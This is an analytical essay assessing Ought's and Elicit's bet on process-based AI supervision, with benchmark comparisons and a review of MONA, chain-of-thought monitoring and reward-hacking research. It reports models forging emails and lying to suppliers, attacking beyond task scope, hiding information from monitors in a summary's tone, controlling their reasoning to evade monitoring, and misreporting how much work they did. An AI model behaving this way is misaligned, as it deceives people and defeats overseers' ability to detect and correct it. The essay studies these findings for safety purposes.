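In Lau and Golder's test, 104 studies from the original reviews reached the screening step, and Elicit kept 70 (67%). Lau and Golder had already adjusted the criteria, so bad criteria are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The company's test may have been easier because it took its irrelevant papers from another search engine and used a language model to remove those that looked too relevant. That filtering affects the rejection rate more than the 93.6% figure, though, and four reviews are a small sample. For a later version, Elicit reported that it kept 97% of relevant papers when screening abstracts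 and rejected 93% of irrelevant ones.

To test extraction, the company compared Elicit's entries with 128 carefully checked answers and measured 94% accuracy. A language model graded the entries, and in earlier work its grades had matched people's 89% of the time. Because that 11% disagreement rate is higher than Elicit's measured error rate of 6%, the true accuracy could be noticeably higher or lower.

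Search was Elicit's weak point in the independent tests. Elicit then published its own test of search, *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026), which used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions for which experts have listed the relevant papers. Elicit's first 50 results missed about two in five of those papers but still did much better than the best of four general web search services, finding 60.3% compared with 40.3%. Prasad, who works at Elicit, limited the rivals to academic sources to make the test fairer.

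Elicit also wrote BioDecisionBench, which tests the reasoning as well as the conclusions in drug development advice. Judging the reasoning fits Ought's original aims. Elicit's agent raised 76.7% of the benchmark's listed considerations, and Claude Opus 5 Max, an Anthropic model, raised 68.8%. However, Elicit chose those considerations itself. It also didn't name the model inside its agent, so the harness may account for all or only part of the lead.

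### Elicit and the deep-research agents

A deep-research agent searches the web for several minutes or longer and writes a report with citations. OpenAI trained its agent by reinforcement learning on tasks that required browsing and running code, and graded the results against known answers or rubrics. Google and Perplexity have disclosed less about how they trained theirs. OpenAI's agent can show what it searched for, but it was rewarded for its results in training, so it belongs near the outcome-based end of Ought's spectrum.

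The best comparison of Elicit with its rivals comes from Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of systems on 100 computer science research questions that called for long answers with sources. Language models scored the answers against rubrics. The table also includes ReAct, a basic loop in which one model alternates between reasoning and using tools.

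| System | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Asta Scholar QA with tables (Ai2) | 87.9 | $1.31 |
| Asta Scholar QA with Gemini 2.5 Flash (Ai2) | 87.7 | $0.13 |
| Elicit | 85.5 | not available |
| SciSpace Deep Review | 84.6 | not available |
| ReAct with GPT-5 | 79.8 | $0.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 67.3 | $0.42 |
| ReAct with o3 | 66.4 | $0.28 |

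Elicit beat OpenAI's agent by about six points, more than the margin of error. Ai2's own workflow did slightly better, and with a cheap Google model it cost about a fourteenth as much as OpenAI's agent. On this task, workflows that people had designed for research clearly beat general agents. Bragg and colleagues traced the advantage of Elicit, SciSpace and Ai2's system to the citation part of the score, which is unsurprising for products built around linking claims to sources.

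These results call for caution because Ai2 both wrote the benchmark and built the top-scoring systems, though it worked with Elicit to test its product fairly. Elicit also used its own search instead of the papers Ai2 provided, so some of its lead over the simple loop may come from finding better sources. The questions were all about computer science, and the test didn't include Google's deep-research agent.

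The results for the simple loop are less encouraging for Elicit. The loop trailed Elicit by 19 points with OpenAI's o3 but by fewer than six with the newer GPT-5, and nobody had to design a workflow to get that improvement. Most of Ai2's specialised systems, by contrast, did slightly worse with GPT-5 than with earlier models. Bragg and colleagues suggested that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for loops of this kind, and that if the trend continued there might be "diminishing value in application-specific workflows", as sceptics of scaffolding would predict.

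Designed workflows still did better across the whole benchmark, which also covers coding, data analysis and complete research projects. Ai2's collection of specialised agents scored 53.0%, compared with 44.0% for the loop with GPT-5, but cost about 11 times as much per problem. Elicit couldn't attempt most of these tasks.

The scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to either side's products in late 2026. Elicit released its first agent two months after the paper appeared, and the deep-research agents now run on newer models.

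### What Elicit's survival shows

Elicit's survival shows that investors and some customers saw value in a specialised research tool even after OpenAI and Google had entered the market. Elicit may still not be profitable, since a company with $31 million of investment can last several years without making a profit.

The strongest evidence is that Elicit has a niche in work that someone will have to defend. According to Elicit, PRISMA 2020, a reporting standard for systematic reviews, requires reviewers to verify every value they extract. A link from each value to its source saves these reviewers a lot of time, even when a rival's summary is just as accurate. Drug companies and patent lawyers have similar reasons to want sources they can check.

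Other companies also think visible steps help sell such products. Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, launched LeapSpace in January 2026. According to *LeapSpace goes live* (2026), it displays the steps behind each answer as it works and explains why it cited each source. In R&D World's *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with writing coach and Claim Radar*, an Elsevier executive said the company's AI research products had several hundred thousand monthly users. Atlas (2026) sells a six-stage pipeline in which the customer approves the scope, outline and final draft before the work goes further. This is closer than Elicit's own agent to Ought's idea of approving steps in advance.

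But customers pay for more than visible steps. When Elicit relaunched its product, it described six users of its agent. Two valued being able to trace claims or review the work, while the others mostly praised the agent's speed, its precision or how little prompting it needed. Elsevier also has an advantage unrelated to step-by-step reasoning. It can offer more than 18 million full-text articles and books from its own and other publishers' collections. That could matter a lot, given the trouble Elicit had opening papers for the mental health review.

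There is also good evidence that a research product can work with almost any capable model. Ai2's question-answering workflow scored 87.7 with a Google model, 86.2 with an Anthropic model and 85.9 with an OpenAI model, while the simple loop's score depended heavily on its model. A company with a good workflow can therefore switch to the cheapest supplier, which helps a small firm survive among much larger ones. But it also means that Elicit can succeed without giving its suppliers any reason to train their models differently.

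For literature questions in 2025, Elicit came close to being the existence proof Ought had wanted. Its fixed workflow produced better-sourced answers than OpenAI's agent, and people could inspect most of its steps. The evidence for Elicit's later agent is weaker and comes mainly from the company's own benchmark. Elicit also now lets a model choose many of the steps its staff used to design.

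## Whether supervised steps made AI safer

Ought built Elicit to prove that process-based AI could compete, with the ultimate aim of making AI safer. It worried that AI systems would game their measures of success. The tests of Elicit measured how well it found and read papers, so they couldn't show whether supervising a system's steps prevents such gaming.

### Models that game their measures

Ought predicted that outcome-based training would eventually give AI an incentive to game its evaluations. By 2026, leading models were doing something like this in tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third in Vending-Bench 2, which scores models on their final bank balance after running a simulated vending-machine business. The AI safety start-up Andon Labs found that Argon had forged confirmation emails, lied to suppliers, exploited billing errors and refused refunds for faulty goods. According to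 iXBT's *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026), Andon Labs also published some of Argon's reasoning, in which the model decided to ignore a refund request because paying would lower its final score.

A defender could call this ruthless play in a game with a stated score, and the examples don't show how often a model behaves this way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models do something related, which is to pursue a task by unauthorised means. In simulated cybersecurity work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on third parties outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs. According to Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and then went past them.

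Astra did this much less when the researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope, so loose instructions caused part of the problem. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found about half as many serious signs of misalignment in Astra as in Sol, so newer models are not worse in every respect. The attack rates fit Ought's expectation that more capable systems will find more unwanted ways to reach a goal, but they don't show that training on results is the cause. To find that out, someone would have to train the same model in two ways and compare the two versions.

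### How MONA changes the incentive

Google DeepMind ran that comparison in 2025, in the work by Farquhar and colleagues. Their method is called MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. MONA credits an action only with the reward it earns immediately and not with later ones, which is the short-sighted (myopic) part. That alone would make a poor planner, so an overseer adds approval for actions that look useful for the rest of the task. The training signal for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ is

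$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but they can't wait to see what the action leads to.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model needs at least two actions together to get an undeserved reward. Take the experiment in which a model writes tests and then a program. It earns one reward if the tests are correct and another for the share of tests that its program passes. Suppose that demanding tests and trivial tests are equally correct, and that the program passes 60% of the demanding ones but all of the trivial ones:

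| | Demanding tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing these tests, ordinary training | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Credit for writing these tests, MONA | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training pushes the model toward trivial tests. MONA removes that incentive, even if the overseer never notices that the tests are trivial. This is the method's main attraction, because developers usually deal with reward hacking by spotting it and changing the reward, and that works only while they can detect it.

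Farquhar and colleagues also proved a general version of this. Under MONA, a model has an incentive to influence its current reward and the overseer's approval of its current action, but no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about what it is doing now.

Ordinary chatbot training works a little like MONA when people rate one reply at a time. Developers move away from this when they train agents on long tasks and reward each step based on the final result.

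### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tried both kinds of training in three settings. In each setting, the two used the same rewards and differed only in how far back those rewards counted.

Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, on two-step tasks. In the programming task, the ordinarily trained model scored higher on the tests it had written, but the MONA model did better on a separate set of good tests. The setup was somewhat artificial because the researchers first told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Otherwise, it was too good at the task to have much to learn.

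In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time, which gave the model a strong incentive to cheat.

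With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One applicant was a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The summary described the finances in reassuring terms and called the job stable. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little money was left over and suggested checking the applicant's employment history. Swapping nationalities across the data sharply reduced this model's score, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The swap did not affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as a model can without knowing nationality.

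This experiment is the most relevant to process-based AI. The rewritten application was a step people could read, and a monitor checked it, but the model still used it to pass a hidden message. Supervising the step wasn't enough to prevent this while the model was also rewarded for the final result.

The third setting was a small grid in which a program had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but the program could block the camera with a box and then push in two, doubling its reward. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, worked out the rates from the data that the DeepMind team had released:

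| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |

These results are good evidence that crediting actions for later rewards can cause reward hacking, and that removing this credit can prevent it. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would matter in practice, because the researchers designed each setting to contain a hack that increased reward. Two-step tasks and a small grid are also much simpler than a project that takes an agent a day.

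### Limits of the protection

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. They say this could severely restrict a very capable AI, which can do a lot of harm in one action.

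MONA will also, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training. In the loan task this was desirable, because the extra reward came from cheating. Where the measure is accurate, as in Go, lower reward means worse performance, and MONA would probably miss a move like AlphaGo's move 37. Developers can compromise by letting rewards count a few steps back. In the grid, a longer horizon made hacking more likely but helped when the overseer's judgements were unreliable. Even with very unreliable judgements, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

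Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking before it causes great harm, and that MONA will become worth its drawbacks once developers can't. Ought similarly expected people to switch when outcome-based systems caused trouble, but hoped the safer design would already be competitive by then.

The protection also depends on where the overseer's approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a score. A fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from the rewritten application, and the quality of that decision determined the score for the rewriting. The hidden messages came back, because a rewritten application that hinted at nationality led the copy to better decisions. A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders who noticed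 the hints would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the rewritten application without knowing why it was good.

Developers now get many of their step labels from sampled continuations. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels for MONA because they depend on what an action leads to. The safety benefit that Ought wanted comes from judging a step before anyone knows how it turned out, which is the expensive part of step feedback. A company can therefore adopt step feedback and get better results from it, but gain little of that safety benefit.

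Heath tried to reduce the expense by replacing the perfect overseer in the grid with two simple learned models, which estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour or of the hack. In the best run the program never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that a program that fails at nearly everything may have no chance to hack. The experiments were also small, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and most results came from single runs. The learned overseer was trained to recognise the hack, whereas MONA was supposed to work without anyone recognising it. So it remains unclear whether an affordable overseer can be good enough.

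### Reading the reasoning instead

Reasoning models may offer a similar benefit with less work. Developers can keep training on results and have a person or another model read the chain of thought for signs of misbehavior. In a 2025 position paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, Korbak and colleagues argued that this is an opportunity for safety, because models that think in human language may reveal an intention to misbehave. They called this kind of monitoring imperfect and fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions might weaken it.

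This is a weaker form of supervision than Ought proposed. A monitor may catch a bad plan, but nothing in the training makes the answer depend on the written reasoning. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions, picked out the cases where a hint had changed the answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often made up false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

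These percentages may make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. In July 2026, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Still, a monitor looking for a specific cause will miss it if the model never writes it down.

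Later measurements were mixed. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's technical report doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning convinced the monitor that the violations were acceptable. AISI also warned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. In other tests, researchers found cases where the reasoning helped a monitor catch problems it missed when it saw only the actions.

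Readable reasoning can also show how a model interprets its situation. In November 2026, OpenAI searched models' written reasoning for suspicions that they were being tested. Depending on the model, these appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined. This matters because a model may behave better when it suspects a test.

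The bigger concern is that models are getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI asked its models to alter their reasoning in specified ways, as a model might need to do to evade a monitor. Financial Express reports that on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when it knew it was being monitored, and some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI is looking for alternatives, including monitoring the network's internal activity.

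Models other than OpenAI's can also control their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro does even better on this kind of test, which didn't exist when the model came out. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of Google's findings on its newer model, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is more reassuring. Argon can often defeat a monitor when it has a reason to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. If that remains true, monitoring will work best on the difficult projects where a model could do the most damage, and less well against harm that takes little reasoning.

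Reading a chain of thought therefore gives some of the benefit of supervised steps with very little loss of performance. It doesn't make the model depend on the steps, whereas the separate calls in Anthropic's experiment on splitting questions did to some extent.

### Why penalising bad reasoning can backfire

If a monitor can spot bad reasoning, developers may be tempted to penalise that reasoning during training. Farquhar and colleagues explain the risk with an agent that is learning to make money on a computer and discovers that it can email people ransomware, malicious software that locks their files until they pay. A scanner catches the code, so the developers add a penalty whenever it raises an alarm. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the scheme or by compressing the code so that the scanner doesn't recognise it. Ordinary training may well favour compression, because it keeps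 the money coming in. The researchers compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

In October 2026 Google described a training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was a small one and not part of any production model, so it wasn't Argon's own training. Cheng quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

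| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention would have grown from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So the pressure led the model to hide many hacks without reducing the total, although its reasoning still revealed nearly two-thirds of all hacks.

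Google also did a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the scorer. The model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, so pressure on the reasoning probably caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning them. This evidence comes from only one pair of small runs. Google avoids training its models directly against its reasoning monitors and has urged other developers to keep reasoning readable too.

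Avoiding such pressure may not be enough, however. In one run of the loan experiment, the DeepMind team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. The researchers suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality, and that it then learned during reinforcement learning to use the information without naming it. If they are right, developers can teach a model to conceal its reasons on a task without scoring its reasoning for that task.

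Google's result is evidence against scoring a model's reasoning while still rewarding its shortcuts. It is weak evidence against Ought's full proposal, which wouldn't reward them. In the process-based iron review, the search component isn't rewarded when readers like the final summary, so training doesn't encourage it to slant its searches or hide that it has. The loan experiment supports this distinction, since the same monitor and rewards led to hidden messages under ordinary training but not under MONA.

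But the result is a serious warning about partial process supervision, the kind developers are most likely to use. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 mainly on final answers but also judged its reasoning for harmlessness. Adding a little process supervision to an outcome-based system can make it look safer while making its remaining faults harder to find. Ought had hoped that small amounts of outcome-based training would be acceptable in a largely process-based world, but these experiments suggest that it matters a great deal where that training is used.

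## Why advocates and sceptics read the record differently

People who followed these bets mostly agree about what happened. Conjecture closed, Elicit moved to agents that plan their own work, and the best-known method for training reasoning models rewards final answers. Some observers conclude that process-based AI lost to end-to-end training. Others think nobody gave it a fair trial, or that its central idea survived in other companies' products.

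### The case that the bets lost

In early 2023, Ought's own team expected outcome-based training to pull far ahead unless builders got better tools for combining model calls. Reasoning models arrived within two years, and Elicit changed its product to suit them. Byun said in *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the company had started rebuilding Elicit around agents in spring 2025. It wanted to keep the product transparent without losing the models' flexibility, because systems that fix too much in advance tend to lose to general methods that use more computation, a pattern known as the bitter lesson.

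In the same interview, Stuhlmüller also conceded that Elicit still fine-tunes models only a little, and mainly so that they run efficiently at scale. He thought it would be "pretty rough" to turn checks on a fuzzy task, such as planning a company's strategy, into a reward for training. Training optimises models so strongly for a reward that occasional checks aren't enough. An imperfect check is still useful on a finished model, because that model isn't learning to get round it. Ought had wanted to use step checks for both training and inspecting AI, but if Stuhlmüller is right, they are much easier to use for inspection.

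Human advice about steps still has value despite end-to-end training. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 did much better with human hints about how to break problems down than when it chose its own steps. Anyone who thinks end-to-end training has already won has to explain that gap or expect developers to close it with more training.

### The case that nobody gave them a fair trial

Elicit runs on models that other companies trained for results, and Conjecture closed before it had explained how to emulate human reasoning. On this view, the two companies' records provide very little evidence about either design.

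Stuhlmüller made a version of this argument in Elicit's *Against RL*, an essay from January 2025. He called reinforcement learning an intermediate step at best for building safe superintelligent systems, and at worst "an incredibly unsafe dead end". He wanted systems to learn more slowly, working out what a piece of evidence justifies before changing their beliefs. His example was a new Elicit feature that hardly anyone uses. A person can ask whether users wanted it, whether the design was bad, or whether it ran more slowly than the prototype, and can learn a lot from one failure, including which conclusions not to draw. Reinforcement learning extracts little from each case, so it suits tasks that a computer can simulate millions of times.

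He accepted Sutton's lesson as a constraint on any alternative, so he would reject a method if nobody could explain how it would turn more computation into better answers, or how it could find something as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37. He also thought people working on alternatives were less ambitious than those scaling up reinforcement learning.

Stuhlmüller predicts in one of the essay's headings that reinforcement learning "will succeed before it fails". This makes the argument hard to test, because answer-trained models could do well for several years whether it is right or wrong.

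The laboratories' efforts also weaken the claim that nobody tried. OpenAI and DeepSeek both experimented with step feedback, and Jia and colleagues describe "significant investment" in step-feedback data across the field. Although these efforts were mostly in mathematics and didn't test Ought's whole design, they were well-funded attempts at a central part of it.

### The case that the idea survived

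Advocates can point to reasoning models, which write out their thinking, and to agents, which leave a record of the tools they use. They can also point to newer products that separate planning from execution. Elicit's agent writes a short program in a language the company designed. The program might screen every paper and then extract data from those that pass, and ordinary software makes sure each step runs. Byun said this lets Elicit promise that document 9,999 gets the same treatment as document 5. Stuhlmüller thought the model companies were moving a little in the same direction, and mentioned a workflows feature from Anthropic.

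Stuhlmüller gave an example of why customers might want this. Elicit's staff asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, then asked how many papers each had really analysed. He paraphrased the typical reply as an admission that the model hadn't analysed 100, and blamed training that rewards output which looks right. The test was informal, and he gave no counts and didn't describe Elicit's own result. A limit on how much computation each product uses per request could also explain the shortfall.

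Some people who doubted Conjecture's plan held a similar view. One reader of its 2024 roadmap thought agents with readable reasoning were the best hope, because developers were already close to building them. The reader wanted Conjecture to improve those agents instead of starting again.

But readable reasoning may not be sound. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on final answers can raise accuracy while leaving the written reasoning inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent. Stuhlmüller himself doubted that the laboratories had adopted Ought's idea. He guessed, calling it speculation, that they grade finished outputs with detailed rubrics but rarely ask whether a model followed a process that one should expect to work.

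### What counts as checking the process

Much of this disagreement comes from different meanings of "process-based". A reasoning model trained on answers may qualify if readable steps are enough, but it clearly does not meet Ought's 2022 definition.

Laboratories that want to monitor a model's reasoning try not to reward or punish what the model writes in it. The readable reasoning that people credit to process supervision is therefore useful for safety partly because developers don't supervise it, which complicates the case for counting reasoning models as a success.

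Stuhlmüller separates a model's written thoughts from its actions. If a model summarises a new paper's conclusions without opening the methods section, the log of what it read will show this, whatever the model wrote in its chain of thought. Such a log is harder to fake than prose, but it can't show how the model used what it read.

Ought's founders have also changed their minds about how to check a system's reasoning. Around 2021 Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer, a tool for looking through the record of a language-model program. Byun said they learned from it that rereading every step in order is inefficient and doesn't scale. It often works better to change an input and see whether the conclusion changes sensibly, or to look for claims that contradict each other. Stuhlmüller wants answers to come with "certificates", evidence that the right reasoning took place, like a formal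 proof in mathematics. He noted that people could check a certificate even if nobody had supervised the process. That is close to checking an outcome, so the most committed advocates now accept methods that their original definition would have classed as outcome-based.

Other writers care more about how the underlying model became capable. The December 2024 forum essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* accepts systems that combine many calls to a language model, but objects to using open-ended reinforcement learning to make the model itself more capable. By that standard, Elicit's method is acceptable, but more worrying when used with reasoning models.

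Byrnes, who had argued that process supervision leaves a harder problem unsolved, normally has in mind AI systems that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. In *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he wrote that the language models of the day got most of their behaviour from pretraining, with a little reinforcement learning on top. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he again said that the threat he works on is brain-like AI, not language models. Elicit's success or failure against its rivals therefore doesn't test his objection.

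### Which result matters

Someone who looks at task scores can defend Elicit, since its workflow beat OpenAI's research agent on literature questions in 2025. Company survival is mixed, since Conjecture closed but Elicit passed $1 million in annual recurring revenue four months after launch, according to Latent Space. Of these measures, influence on the leading laboratories was closest to Ought's original purpose, but it is the one with the least evidence.

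Customers can be delighted with Elicit even if the alignment work has not succeeded, and Stuhlmüller sets himself a harder test than pleasing them. He told The Cognitive Revolution that what matters most is how governments and large AI projects make decisions as AI transforms the world, and that this could still go either way. In Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an April investor update, he wrote that society didn't seem on track to reduce the risks of AI to a reasonable level in time. His Foresight Institute profile describes Ought in the past tense, as having explored process supervision as an approach to alignment.

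Conjecture's Alfour doubts that anyone can yet judge such contests. In Clearer Thinking's *Is AI going to ruin everything?* (2025), he called alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it isn't yet a science. He said researchers have no objective benchmarks for progress and no agreed way to tell which method is better. This is a fair warning about claims to have solved alignment, but it doesn't justify ignoring the record, because researchers can count errors and hidden hacks without a complete theory of alignment.

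### Money, timing and the choice of product

Conjecture and Elicit had little money by the industry's standards, having raised about $41 million between them. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). That is about 73 times as much, though outsiders knew little else about the company.

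Money limited what Conjecture could test. When a reader of the roadmap asked why an "Empty Language Model" would be so expensive, Leahy replied that he couldn't afford the computers or the team to begin such research. Another reader thought a PhD student with two graphics processors might make progress on it. If that reader was right, Conjecture could have published a small demonstration, and lack of money is a poor excuse. Leahy also said that the choice to use AI that people can't understand is ultimately political, so more money alone wouldn't have saved the plan.

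The laboratories could afford step labels, though, so a shortage of money doesn't explain their decisions. DeepSeek preferred answers that a program could check, and that preference is evidence about the method, at least for mathematics and code.

Timing hurt Ought. It ran its early experiments with models too weak to do many of the steps, and by the time models could do them well, they could also do much longer tasks alone. Byun said even the rebuild that Elicit began in 2025, which had felt late, was "maybe a little bit early" in retrospect.

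Slow progress toward Ought's larger goal may reflect the market as much as the method. Ought wanted to help with questions whose answers are hard to check, and Stuhlmüller told investors that this also makes the work hard to sell, because organisations like to buy things with a measurable payoff. The best market Elicit had found was health economics, in which drug companies estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost. About 30% of the 20 largest drug companies had signed agreements. But Stuhlmüller admitted that much of this work is about persuading authorities to accept a drug, and that the field isn't the most central one for managing the arrival of advanced AI.

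The move away from rigid workflows is harder to blame on circumstances. Elicit had customers, investors and access to good models, but still found that a fixed sequence of steps couldn't handle many of the questions people asked.

### Whether Ought influenced the laboratories

In October 2023 Elicit listed pioneering process supervision as one of its two main contributions to AI safety. OpenAI's 2023 paper on step feedback is some evidence of influence. It cited Ought's essay when it argued that the method was safer, so OpenAI's researchers knew the argument and found it useful.

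Uesato, who helped run DeepMind's comparison, had earlier taken part in discussions with Ought and commented on a draft of Ought's essay. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, says that the comparison built on previous work. Ought, DeepMind and OpenAI seem to have been exchanging ideas, so it is difficult to say whether Ought caused the research, or what any of them would have done without the others.

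The case for influence on readable reasoning is weaker. DeepSeek's model learned to write long solutions because they led to more right answers, which would have happened without any safety argument. Workflow features also have an obvious commercial purpose. Stuhlmüller noted the resemblance to Elicit's method in the 2026 interview, but he didn't claim credit for it. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that Ought helped give step feedback a safety rationale.

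### How Ought's expectations turned out

| What Ought expected in 2022 | What happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes would leave a gap on tasks whose results are slow or hard to measure | Models improved fastest where people can easily check results | Mostly right |
| Supervising steps would fill that gap | Elicit sells such work, but there is no good comparison on long-range forecasts or policy | Unproven |
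| AI trained on outcomes would come to game its measures | Leading models did so in tests | Mostly right, though tests on leading models haven't isolated the cause |
| Builders would face strong pressure to tune systems end to end | Laboratories did this with reasoning models and agents | Right |
| Impressive results from step feedback might change researchers' habits | Interest rose after 2023, then answer feedback became standard where programs can check answers | Right for a while |
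| Trouble with early advanced AI would lead people to switch for the most important uses | Laboratories mainly added monitoring | Wrong so far |
| Most systems could be largely process-based when AI transforms the world | The leading models aren't | Unlikely on the present course |
| Elicit would reach a new milestone each year | It reached several, one to two years late | Partly right |

The gap that Ought predicted is real, but the tasks that fall into it change over time. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but testing it would take years. However, *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns that a task may look impossible to verify partly because of what current models can and can't do. Rubrics, for example, have already made it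 possible to train models on writing research reports. Ought's prediction is probably safest for long-range forecasts, since better models don't shorten the wait to find out whether a forecast was right.

Ought expected its deadline to fall around the time AI transforms the world. One such milestone is the point at which laboratories would rather lose all their human researchers than all their AI ones, and in April 2026 Stuhlmüller put the median forecast for it at about 2030. By that forecast, advocates have only a few years left.

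Specialists have seen problems in tests that bear on Ought's condition for a switch, but nobody has traced them to outcome-based training by showing that a different method would have prevented them.

In 2025 the podcast host Spencer Greenberg suggested to Alfour that agents with access to bank accounts and email would soon produce shocking failures that might change people's thinking. Alfour was very sceptical. He expected people to stop using agents for tasks that visibly went wrong but keep using them for others. He thought that someone whose life was damaged by a model over several months might never connect the damage to the model, and that people would dismiss a rare disaster as bad luck. He also accused developers of lobbying to shift responsibility to the companies and people who use their models.

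The laboratories' response fits his forecast better than Ought's. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, left a San Francisco event on self-improving AI with the impression that plans for controlling it depended almost entirely on monitoring chains of thought.

Some users, such as the drug companies Byun described, did choose step-by-step systems for important work. These companies would need to justify their claims to regulators and to whoever pays for the drug even if AI models never misbehaved. Their choice therefore supports Ought's view that process matters in high-stakes work, but not its prediction about what would make people switch.

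Alfour has since turned to policy. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he says he originated a plan at ControlAI to inform policymakers about the risk of extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. Conjecture's roadmap had assumed that people would choose not to race toward it, and Alfour now works directly to bring about that choice.
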